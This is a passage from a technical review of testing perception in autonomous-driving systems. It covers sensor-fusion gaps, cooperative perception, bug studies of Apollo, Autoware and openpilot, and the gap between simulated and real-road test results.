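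Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections during the drives, which they think kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average over a whole recording hides such gaps. Their lidar software uses clustering rather than a neural network, so the study shows how a planner reacts to lost detections but not how often a neural network would lose them.

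### What fusion can hide

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often one sensor detects what another misses. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

| | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
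| All objects | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian in about 29% of cases, but the actual share was 37%. Distance explains part of the difference, since distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But even among all objects within ten metres, both detectors missed 5%, compared with about 3% if the misses were independent. Requirements for redundant detectors have to limit these joint failures.

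The miss rates seem to overstate the danger in traffic. Cao and colleagues counted an object as detected only if the IoU, measured from above, exceeded 0.3, which is harder to achieve for a box as small as a pedestrian's. If the box is 70 centimetres wide, a sideways error of 40 centimetres counts as a miss, although a car could still brake for the person.

A fusion network learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor at each location, and engineers cannot read this from its weights. Cao and colleagues propose an explicit map of the expected recall of the camera and the lidar by distance, direction and point density. Adding it to four fusion detectors raised mAP by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. These gains are small, but a reviewer can check the map against data before deployment, unlike a learned weight. The map does not account for weather or light, so the camera's expected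 recall would be the same at night as at noon.

Good fusion can also hide a broken sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fusion may compensate for degraded data without identifying which sensor is at fault. The car then appears to work normally but has lost redundancy, so a second fault could leave it without reliable perception. A tester therefore has to disable or disturb one sensor at a time and check both the detections and whether the system reports the fault. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tool that injects camera and lidar faults into Apollo and searches for those that make it drive unsafely.

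*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of five camera-radar fusion designs. Even moderate disturbances of the camera images severely reduced performance, while disturbances of the radar data had less effect. This suggests that the networks relied mainly on the camera and that the radar could not compensate for disturbed images.

### When the data come from other cars

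In cooperative perception, a car also receives data by radio from other vehicles or roadside sensors, so it can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The sender may transmit its raw sensor data, the features its network extracted from that data, or its list of detected objects.

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of cooperative perception systems into six types. Cooperation introduces three of them, when shared data cause a car that would have been right on its own to miss an object, misplace it or report one that doesn't exist. In the other three, the car makes one of these mistakes itself and the shared data fail to correct it. In tests on recorded simulator data, most configurations left errors uncorrected more often than they introduced new ones. Cooperation worked best when all the vehicles used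 lidar, since cameras measure distance less accurately.

Shared data is less useful when it is late or gives the wrong position. If a message about a car travelling at 50 km/h is one second old, the car may have moved about 14 metres. If the sender's estimate of its own heading is wrong by 0.6 degrees, it will misplace an object 50 metres away by about half a metre. Guo and colleagues simulated delays of 0.5 to 1 second, and position errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis combined with heading errors of up to 0.6 degrees. In the CARLA simulator, they measured a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

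| Perception | Normal | Delayed data | Position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on its own | 69.1 | unaffected | unaffected |
| Shared raw data | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Shared features (F-Cooper) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| Shared features (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Shared object lists | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

Cooperation improved driving under normal conditions, but three of the eight combinations with faulty data did worse than the car on its own. V2X-ViT had the best score with good data and the worst with delayed data, so a ranking based only on good data would have been misleading. In one simulation, a pedestrian crossed from behind an obstruction. The car stopped when the data was accurate, but with position errors it miscalculated the pedestrian's position, did not slow down in time and hit them.

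The differences are based on few drives. With delayed data, V2X-ViT's collision rate rose from 26.3% (five of 19 routes) to 42.1% (eight routes), compared with 36.8% (seven routes) for the car on its own, so one or two routes could change the order. Guo and colleagues also used roadside sensors as the senders in all their driving tests and examined sharing between cars only on recorded data. Engineers can survey a roadside unit's position precisely because it stays in one place, but a moving car has to estimate its position continuously, so errors of this kind may well be more common when the data come from other cars.

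## Bug records from Apollo, Autoware and openpilot

Public code repositories record defects that developers found and fixed, whereas researchers who alter images or point clouds look for failures that developers may never have encountered. Apollo, Autoware and openpilot all keep their code on GitHub, where a developer proposes each change in a "pull request" that shows the edited lines and usually explains the problem. The project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it.

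### 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, collected the records of Apollo and Autoware up to mid-July 2019. They searched the titles and tags of merged pull requests for words such as "fix", "bug" and "incorrect", which gave 766 candidates. Two researchers examined each candidate separately and then resolved their disagreements. This left 243 bugs in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, although 45 of the Autoware entries are duplicates.

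They assigned each bug one of 13 root causes, one of 20 symptoms and one of 18 components. The table groups the root causes.

| Root cause | Apollo | Autoware | Share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 74 | 65 | 27.9% |
| Small slips: wrong assignment, calculation or condition, or a missing condition | 72 | 54 | 25.3% |
| Other programming errors: memory, data structures, timing of parallel tasks, internal or external interfaces | 22 | 20 | 8.4% |
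| Configuration, such as build and installation settings | 34 | 102 | 27.3% |
| Documentation | 36 | 13 | 9.8% |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 1.4% |

The first three rows are ordinary coding errors, which account for 307 bugs, or 62%. None of the 13 root causes is a badly trained network or a flaw in the training data.

Perception had 83 bugs (16.6%), second to planning, which had 135. Of the perception bugs, 55 were in object detection, 17 in the fusion of detections and 11 in tracking. Of the same 83, 39 made a component crash or stopped the software from building, and only 12 directly affected driving, such as by mishandling a traffic light, compared with 90 of the 135 planning bugs. Most of the perception bugs were therefore faults in the software around the networks.

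Garcia and colleagues argue that testing research has focused too much on object detection and should pay more attention to planning. Their bug counts support studying planning but give little reason to worry less about detection, because a network's mistakes are hard to find in a code repository.

### openpilot and later fixes

openpilot is an open-source Level 2 system. Tang and colleagues summarise a study of 235 openpilot bugs, drawn from 1,293 pull requests and 694 reported issues. It does have a category for faults in neural networks. The largest category, however, was the interface with different car models, at 31%, followed by planning and control at 26%. Networks, hardware and the user interface shared the remaining 43%.

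Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) returned to Apollo and Autoware in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using records up to November 2023. They classified 1,331 fixes, 993 of them from Autoware, by what developers changed. In their breakdown by algorithm, detection of objects and surroundings accounted for 4.0%, sensor fusion for 0.8% and sensor data processing for 0.4%, while evasive manoeuvres accounted for 11.0%. They counted 35 repairs to configuration and environment settings within the perception module, and 29 changes to object detection in the whole dataset.

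The 16.6% figure for perception's share of bugs counts everything in the perception module, including build errors, while the 5.2% figure counts only fixes to particular algorithms, so the difference does not show that the share fell. Chen and colleagues also considered only pull requests that changed a single file, which leaves out larger repairs. Autoware, which supplied three quarters of the fixes, has a large planning module that attracts many outside contributors.

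### What the repositories leave out

A commit that replaces a network's weights does not show which pedestrians the network now finds or misses. The training data would help, but companies often keep it private. openpilot's developers, for example, train its networks on recordings that users' devices upload to the company's servers, so an outsider cannot check the labels.

Many failures never reach a repository. Unlike a program that crashes, a detector that overlooks a cyclist produces no error message, so someone has to notice the mistake, connect it to the software and report it. Even then, developers may work around a weak network in ordinary code. Tang and colleagues cite a study of Apollo's 28 networks that found code for discarding invalid outputs and compensating for imperfect ones. A researcher who finds a fix to such code would probably record a coding error, even if the network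 was the original problem.

The bug reports that do exist often lack the detail needed to reproduce the bug. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) searched 9,711 merged pull requests for bugs that led to collisions or other driving violations, but recreated only six in simulation because few reports explained how to trigger the bug.

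Reports from the road provide a partial check on the repository records. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analyzes reports of disengagements, in which an automated car hands control back to its human driver. It attributes 17% of disengagements to perception and lists inaccurate object detection among the five main causes. The 17% is close to the share Garcia and colleagues found, but this is probably a coincidence, because drivers take over when the car is misbehaving or seems about to, while nearly half of the perception bugs in the repositories were software crashes and build errors.

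### Faults in training, and tests that should catch them

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) studied deep-learning software beyond cars in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* to catalogue the faults that driving repositories mostly miss. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has five main branches: the design of the model, the format of its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the software library. The training branch includes wrong labels, unbalanced data and an unsuitable learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. Such faults seldom cause an error message, so the program runs to the end and produces a network that is worse than it should be.

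Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella then used real faults of this kind to build *DeepCrime* (2021), a mutation testing tool. In ordinary mutation testing, a tester puts a small error into a program, for example by replacing "more than" with "at least", and runs the existing tests on this altered program, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the tests are too weak to detect that error.

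DeepCrime has 24 ways of creating such mutants, including mislabelling some training images, removing part of the data and changing the learning rate. It retrains the network from scratch for each mutant. Because training involves chance, two runs of the same program may reach accuracies of 91.0% and 91.4%, so a mutant's accuracy of 90.9% could also be due to chance. DeepCrime therefore trains both the original and the mutant many times and counts the mutant as killed only if the difference is statistically significant and reasonably large.

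An engineer could check a pedestrian test set the same way, by removing every wheelchair user from the training images and retraining the detector several times. If recall on the test set doesn't change, the mutant survives. Either the test set has too few wheelchair users to show the difference, or the original detector could not find them. Neuron coverage would not reveal either problem.

With 20 runs for the original and 20 for each of 24 mutants, the engineer would have to train the network 500 times, which is feasible for a small classifier but hardly for a large lidar detector. The choice of mutants also limits the result. A car has many sensors and interfaces, and Zampetti et al. (2022), in *Empirical characterization of software bugs*, warn that general-purpose lists of mutations may not capture faults in them.

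### Missing labels

Wrong labels can come from unclear instructions to annotators or from simple oversight. Kang and colleagues (2022) built a system called Fixy to find such errors in driving data. Fixy learns from existing labels what is normal, such as the usual size and speed of a car, and ranks possible errors so that a person can check the most suspicious ones first. If a detector finds a plausible car in a steady position over many frames where the annotators drew no box, Fixy ranks that car near the top.

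In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, Kang and colleagues found label errors in about 70% of the validation scenes. Each scene contains many objects over many frames, and one missing object is enough for the scene to count, so the figure is not the share of labels that were wrong. Fixy's rankings were up to twice as precise as those of earlier methods.

Missing labels train the network to treat visible people as background, and they lower the better detector's score in testing. If the annotators missed five of the 100 pedestrians in a test set, a detector that finds all 100 gets a precision of 95%, because its five extra boxes count as false positives. A detector that overlooks the same five people gets a perfect score. Fixy is least useful for the most dangerous omissions, since it relies on a detector to suggest missing objects. If both the annotators and the detector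 overlook a wheelchair user, Fixy has no candidate to rank.

### When the car runs the network differently

A network with good weights can still give wrong outputs in the car. Engineers train networks with one framework, a software library that carries out the arithmetic, and usually convert them to a leaner framework for the vehicle. Apollo trains with PaddlePaddle and runs PaddleInference in the car, where Autoware uses TensorRT. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such pairs of frameworks give the same outputs.

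The tool takes apart the networks that Apollo and Autoware use, changes some of the operations and reassembles them into new networks. It runs each new network on real driving data in both frameworks. It reports a fault if the in-car framework crashes, only one of the two outputs contains an invalid number, or the outputs differ by more than 0.1.

In six hours, Scalpel built 588 networks for Apollo, of which 512 were valid. It found 16 crashes and 21 or 22 output errors (the paper gives both numbers), and developers have confirmed ten of the crashes. The framework's own optimisation caused four of the crashes, for example by discarding data that a later step needed. Others came from missing functions, lack of memory, incompatible settings and mismatched software versions. Most output errors came from operations that the two frameworks implement differently or from loss of numerical precision.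 In Autoware, the tool found nine crashes and 16 output errors.

Zou and colleagues counted each network that triggered an output error as a separate bug, so several bugs may share a cause. They also tested altered networks on a workstation, so they did not measure how often the networks that Apollo ships fail in a car. However, the 0.1 limit may be too high. If a pedestrian's confidence score is 0.38 in training and 0.30 in the car, the difference is only 0.08, yet Autoware would discard the detection at its default threshold of 0.35.

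openpilot's developers have met a similar problem in their own code. Their networks sometimes expect a larger image than the camera supplies, so the software fills in the border. In one case the training program repeated the pixels at the edge, while the program in the car filled the border with zeros. The network then received images unlike any it had learned from, and its outputs got worse. The developers made mistakes of this kind four times, as the training and driving programs were separate and each changed often.

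### Two repairs

Chen and colleagues reproduce a bug from Autoware that shows how a programmer repairs ordinary perception code. One component stores the latest signals from the car's own perception system and from an external source. When a message arrives, the component compares the message's time with that of the last perception message. If the gap is too long, it should delete the perception signals because they are out of date, but the faulty version deleted the external signals.

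The bug kept old perception data in use. If the camera last saw a green traffic light and then stopped updating, while a roadside transmitter reported that the light had turned red, the software would have deleted the red signal and kept the green one. The fix changed the variable `latest_external_msg_` to `latest_perception_msg_` on one line. A programmer can recheck it by sending the component two messages with timestamps that are too far apart and seeing which signals remain. This test can also run automatically after every later change.

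In 2019, openpilot had a fault that no such edit could fix. Users complained that their cars were leaving the lane on clearly marked roads. At the time, openpilot steered by the lane lines it detected, and in these cases it detected a line down the middle of the lane. Nothing in the driving code explained this. The developers collected more examples and noticed that all came from bright daylight.

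The developers found the cause in the training data. Sunlight reflecting off the car's bonnet made a white patch, which the automatic labelling software labelled as a lane marking just ahead of the car. Because the patch moved with the car, the software reconstructed it as a continuous line along the road. The driving network learned this error from the labels. The developers added correctly labelled examples of reflections, retrained the detector that produced the labels, and then trained a new driving network.

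In Autoware, a programmer could trace the wrong signal to the line of code that kept it, but openpilot's developers had to find what the failures had in common and then search for the same pattern in data that outsiders cannot see. The Autoware fix also needs less rechecking because it affects only one branch of one function. openpilot's retrained network needed checking in bright sunlight, in the rain, at night and on unmarked roads.

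### Tracing a crash to a component

Developers have to know which component failed before they choose either kind of repair. Apollo's components exchange more than 100 messages a second, and Wan and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can spend half a day or more on a single recorded drive. Their method automates the search by determining what would have happened if one component had worked perfectly.

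A simulator makes this possible because it stores the true position of every object. To replace perception, the tool gives Apollo the true list of objects. It can replace prediction with the paths the simulated road users will take, localisation with the car's true position, and control by moving the car exactly as planned. Planning has no perfect substitute, so the tool tests it first by replacing everything else. If the car still crashes, the fault is in planning. Otherwise, the tool replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time and reports the first module whose replacement prevents the crash.

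The tool then looks for the last moment at which a correct output would still have helped. If perception sends ten messages a second for a minute, there are 600 to consider. The tool reruns the simulation with perfect perception in only the second half of the drive. If this prevents the crash, the decisive message is in that half; otherwise, it is in the first. Halving the range each time narrows 600 messages to one in about ten simulations. No two simulations unfold identically, so the tool matches messages between runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

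Wan and colleagues tested the method in Apollo 7.0 on eight real bugs, the six they had recreated and two from earlier research. It identified the right component and message every time, taking 17 minutes for the one perception bug and two to four minutes for each planning bug. With faults that the researchers inserted, it always identified the right component but missed the right message once.

The method assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this by pointing out that Waymo's cars could drive about 18,000 miles between disengagements, so two independent faults in the same mile should be extremely rare. But faults in a driving system are often not independent. In the Tempe crash, perfect perception would have given the woman a steady label, which would have preserved her movement history, and perfect prediction would have supplied her true path whatever the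 label. Either might well have prevented the crash. The tool tries perception first, so it would have stopped there without reporting the software that discarded her history or the one-second delay in braking.

Knowing which component is faulty also helps more with code than with a neural network. For one planning bug, Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code that ran in a failed case with those that ran in a successful one. This cut the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, which included the faulty check. The same comparison would find nothing in a neural network, which runs the same lines whether or not it detects the pedestrian. For a network, the tool can supply the input that led to the error, but the developers still have to work out what was missing from the network's training.

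## Whether simulation results hold on real roads

Wan and colleagues could trace a crash to one component because a simulator let them repeat the drive with perfect perception. But a repair that prevents a crash in a simulator may not prevent it on a street. This reality gap can give testers false confidence if the simulator is easier than the real road, because the car passes tests that it would fail in reality. A simulator that is artificially harder can cause false alarms, so testers look for defects that the car does not have.

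*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both kinds of error in one experiment. The experiment ran the same two driving systems in a simulator, on a physical car, and in two settings that combine simulation with a physical car.

### One small car, four test settings

The car was a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle, with a front camera and a depth sensor that served as its lidar and had a range of five metres. It drove around a four-by-four-metre track in a laboratory, where a motion-capture system measured its position 100 times a second to within a millimetre. The researchers also built a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car, its sensors and the track.

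One driving system was an end-to-end network of the DAVE-2 type, which steered from camera images. The researchers trained it on 50 laps of real driving in the same laboratory. The other was a modular system that grouped depth points into obstacles without a neural network and planned a path around them. It got its position from the motion-capture system, so the tests did not cover localisation errors.

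| Test setting | Sensor data | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real |
| Real test | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, the physical car drives across the real floor while the simulator calculates what its sensors would detect at that position in the virtual room. In mixed reality, the simulator draws only the virtual objects and lays them over the real camera image. At each pixel of the depth data, the software keeps the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces, so a virtual box hides the wall behind it.

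The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard course had one in a bend and another immediately after it. A third course was in a different room, with a busier background and narrower lane markings that the network had never seen. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
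| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, every setting gave the right answer. On the hard one, the simulator wrongly predicted that the end-to-end network would fail and that the modular system would succeed. In the new room, it wrongly predicted that the end-to-end network would succeed. A tester could not have corrected for these errors by assuming that the simulator was consistently too strict or too lenient.

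The researchers also compared the paths the car took, using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end network on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. Much of the larger distance is probably due to the simulated runs ending early, on average less than halfway round.

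Mixed reality reproduced the real outcomes best, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 16% and 84%, so the exact match for the modular system may be partly luck. In mixed reality, that system also got somewhat further round the hard course before it failed.

### Separating sensing from vehicle motion

A simulated run can differ from a real one because the sensors receive different data (the perception gap) or because the car responds differently to the same commands (the actuation gap). Either gap can change how the whole system behaves.

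To find the cause of the real failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the Fréchet distance between simulation and reality fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real failures therefore came from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean. The team could not repeat this test with the end-to-end network, which has no list of obstacles to replace.

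This result also shows the risk of deliberately testing with perfect perception. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that Euro NCAP, the European vehicle-safety rating programme, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests and combines those tests with physical checks. Such a virtual test can assess the planner, but it would have passed the modular system on a course where the real car failed half the time.

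The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. When the researchers sent identical steering commands to both, the simulated car turned left and right in circles of the same average radius, 0.98 metres. The real car's turns had a radius of 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left, apparently because its steering had an asymmetry that the digital twin lacked. In sharp turns, the simulated path deviated from the real one by 0.38 metres. The simulated car also reportedly travelled 30% farther than the real one in three seconds but at a lower average speed, a result that is hard to interpret.

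When a real car drove using simulated sensors, the turning errors disappeared, as one would expect. But the end-to-end network still failed every run on the hard course, so better motion did not make up for unrealistic images. The network had learned from real photographs, and the simulated images had a structural similarity of only 0.21 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, largely because most of their pixels came from the real camera.

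Mixed reality can misalign virtual objects with real ones. A single virtual obstacle 120 centimetres ahead overlapped its real counterpart with an IoU of 0.90, but for two obstacles placed to the sides at 160 centimetres, the IoU was only 0.29. Mixed reality also requires a physical car and precise tracking, so it cannot replace thousands of simulated runs. The researchers suggest using simulation for broad early testing and repeating the critical cases in the more realistic settings.

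Perception mattered more than motion for a slow, toy-sized car indoors, but errors in modelling tyres and brakes could matter far more on a wet road at 80 km/h.

### Why model-level and system-level tests disagree

A network can also do well on recorded data, even from real roads, and still drive badly, because the recording does not change when the network makes a mistake.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and its network keeps it pointing one degree to the left of the lane's direction. The car drifts sideways by

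drift = speed × time × sin(angle) = 10 × 5 × 0.0175 ≈ 0.87 metres

in five seconds, enough to leave many lanes. A second network is also wrong by one degree, but to the left and right in alternate frames, so its errors almost cancel out. On a recording, the two networks have the same mean squared error.

The car's movement can also lead the network to correct an error. If the first network steers back by three degrees for every metre the car is off-centre, the drift stops at a third of a metre, where the correction equals the one-degree error. If all its training images came from the centre of the lane, it may not steer back. A recording by a careful human driver contains few off-centre images, so testing the network on it cannot show whether it will steer back.

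*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the first empirical comparison of offline and online testing, using data from a simulator. In a follow-up on end-to-end steering networks, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues found that tests on stored data missed many safety violations that appeared when the network drove. Large errors on stored data, however, did lead to severe violations. Poor offline results are therefore a good reason to reject a steering network, though passing offline tests is only weak evidence for accepting it.

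### Disturbed cameras on a real street

In the 2026 tests with a Volkswagen Passat, lost lidar detections were a poor predictor of bad driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues also used that car to test an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. They had trained it on 150 drives along the same 450-metre street.

They applied 41 kinds of disturbance to a recording, including noise, blur, artificial weather and colour changes, and measured how much each one altered the network's steering. They then added the disturbances to the live camera images on the street, except for five that took too long to compute. They started with the disturbances at full strength and reduced the strength after each failure. The table compares the measurements for both sensors.

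| Measured on the recording | Measured on the street | Rank correlation | Shared among the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: mean squared steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 | 0 |
| Camera: largest steering error | Unsteady steering | 0.48 | 1 |
| Lidar: lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 | 2 |
| Lidar: error in objects' positions | Distance from the normal path | 0.17 | 1 |

The last column probably overstates the disagreement where it involves failure rates. The researchers seem to have done only one drive for each disturbance at each strength, so many cases have the same failure rate and the choice of the worst five is partly arbitrary.

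Individual cases support the argument about accumulating errors. Changing the white balance hardly affected the average steering error on the recording but produced one command that was wrong by about a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. The car still completed the route. Glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, produced a modest mean squared error of 0.23, yet the car steered too far in the bends and failed at the three highest strengths. Even in the run it completed, it was on average 1.29 metres from its normal path. Artificial raindrops produced a higher error of 0.80, but the car completed the route even at full strength.

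These correlations are much weaker than the 0.91 that Schreier and colleagues found between detection scores and collisions. The results are compatible because Schreier and colleagues compared 16 detectors of varying quality in one simulator, while the Passat tests compared disturbances of the same system on a street. A model-level score may be good enough to pick the better of two detectors without showing which conditions will make the car crash.

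The Passat tests also give the best evidence so far that training on altered images helps on real roads. Lu and colleagues had found that such training hardly improved traffic-light detection on real photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their network with one disturbed copy of each training image, then alternated between the retrained and original networks on the street, with three drives per condition.

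| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, although the network was trained and tested on the same street. The researchers did not report results for a network given the same amount of extra training on undisturbed images, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

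The original network passed the test with artificial raindrops at full strength but failed all three drives with real ones. Those drives used a longer route, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a tester who used only the artificial raindrops would have wrongly concluded that the network could cope with rain on the windscreen.

### What 235 studies compare

Many studies besides these two experiments examine the reality gap, but few test whether a difference between simulation and reality changes the outcome of a test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review from October 2026, covers 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. Of these, 56 concern cameras alone, 23 lidar alone and 10 radar alone, while 16 combine several sensors. Little of this work therefore addresses radar or sensor fusion, though many cars depend on both.

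About three quarters of the studies propose a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones. Seventy-six studies use full-size vehicles, while 91 report no physical equipment. The reviewers sorted the measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and three used all four. Measuring only how closely simulated images resemble real ones cannot show whether the remaining difference would change a test result from a pass to a failure.

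The reviewers recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world, and reporting separately the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in the real world. Suppose a car drives 100 scenarios in a simulator and on a test track and fails ten in each, but only five scenarios fail in both. The results agree in 90 scenarios, yet the simulator has missed half of the real failures. The same caution applies to safety cases that depend on simulated evidence, such as the one for the emergency-braking system SMIRK.

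### Making simulated sensors more realistic

One way to narrow the perception gap is image translation, in which a network redraws each simulated frame to look like a photograph. These networks are usually generative adversarial networks or diffusion models, like the tools that generate test images in fog or snow. The review counts 12 studies that use adversarial networks and 14 that use diffusion models, though some of these studies generate traffic or lidar data rather than camera images.

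Neural rendering, which six studies use, starts from a real street instead. Software reconstructs the scene from recorded images and then calculates what a camera would see from other positions. This matters for system-level tests because a car that swerves needs images from places where the recording car never drove. In a neural radiance field, one common method, a network stores a colour and an opacity for every point in space. To draw a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up

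pixel colour = Σ (share of light not yet blocked) × (opacity) × (colour)

For example, if the ray passes through grey haze that is 20% opaque and then meets a solid red car, the pixel is 0.2 × grey + 0.8 × red. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs, which a computer can draw faster.

Both approaches can introduce errors. A translation network can erase a pedestrian, which makes a difficult test easy, or add an obstacle that causes a false alarm. A reconstruction may match the recorded images perfectly but be wrong when viewed from far off the recorded route. Images that look alike to people can also produce different responses inside a network, so the network may not respond to a realistic image as it would to a real one. Neither approach addresses the actuation gap.

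### Flaky simulators

Some simulators give different results when a tester runs the same test twice, and such tests are called flaky. One common cause is that the simulator and the driving software often run as separate programs, so a busy computer may deliver a camera image late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, which can be enough to change whether it hits a pedestrian.

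Flakiness makes a single verdict unreliable. If a car fails a scenario in 20% of runs, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing a pass, and even ten runs will all pass about 11% of the time. Regression testing is affected more. Two runs of the same software will give different verdicts in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, so a tester may blame or credit a new version for a difference that is due to chance.

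The remedy is to repeat each test and report a failure rate, but repetition cannot correct a simulator that makes the same error every time. More simulated runs of the small car's modular system would probably have produced more misleading passes, like the first eight. A perfectly repeatable simulator is not necessarily more realistic, either. The real car succeeded in four runs and failed in four on the same course, so a simulator that always gave the same result would have been misleading whether that result was a pass or a failure.

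Using several simulators can help expose each one's peculiarities. But if they share an unrealistic assumption, such as noise-free sensors, they may all produce the same wrong result.

### What testers say about simulation

Practitioners rely on simulation mainly because real tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at ten companies and surveyed 100 people who had worked on driving systems, about half of them at research institutes. In the survey, 87% used simulation and 57% tested real vehicles. Only 8% had tested on more than 100,000 kilometres of road. Two interviewees said that setting up scenarios on a closed course often took between two weeks and a month.

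Many respondents valued simulators for regression testing, in which they replayed recorded drives through each new version of the software. They seldom measured delays in simulation, because a simulated platform has no hardware delay, but about half measured them in real tests. During road tests in California, one interviewee's team found that their system struggled to distinguish lane lines at sunset, a problem they had not anticipated when planning scenarios.

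The reality gap was not among the four needs that came out of the interviews. When survey participants rated those needs, 68% called better labelling tools important or very important, 63% said the same of finding unusual situations, 51% of building complex scenarios and 48% of faster testing.

Three years later, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed another 100 practitioners and researchers and put open questions to 27 of them. About 51% of the written answers mentioned differences between simulation and reality, second only to the shortage of unusual test cases, at 59%. Respondents complained about unrealistic lighting and sensor noise, and about tests on recordings, where "it is hard to measure the perception error on downstream modules". Practitioners mostly worried about the discrepancy itself, while researchers concentrated on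 building better simulators.

The two surveys do not prove that concern has grown, because the later percentages count answers rather than people and the earlier survey asked participants to rate a fixed list. Both teams also found many participants through their own contacts and public code repositories, so neither sample represents the industry. But the complaints do match the experiments, in which noise-free sensor data and the lack of feedback in recordings misled testers.

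### When the network only drives

End-to-end networks make all of this harder because testers cannot check perception separately. None of the developers Lou and colleagues interviewed worked on such networks, explaining that they overfitted and handled complicated traffic badly. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 20% of participants worked on end-to-end networks, mostly at research institutes. Both samples provide little evidence about companies such as Tesla that have since adopted the design.

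The end-to-end testers were the least satisfied group in that survey. A fifth of them, only about four people, leaned towards saying their current methods did not meet their requirements. None used white-box testing, which relies on full knowledge of a program's internal workings. About two thirds used tests that check only inputs and outputs, and half used partial information from inside the network, for example by estimating which parts of an image influenced a decision.

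A system-level test does not explain a deep network's decisions, but a tester can partly explain them by changing one thing at a time. If a car brakes before a crossing, the tester can repeat the run in mixed reality with and without a virtual pedestrian. A car that brakes both times may be responding to the crossing rather than the person. If so, it would be likely to hit someone who steps out elsewhere. This method works without access to the network's internals, but it takes many runs, and the car may respond differently to a virtual pedestrian than to a real one.

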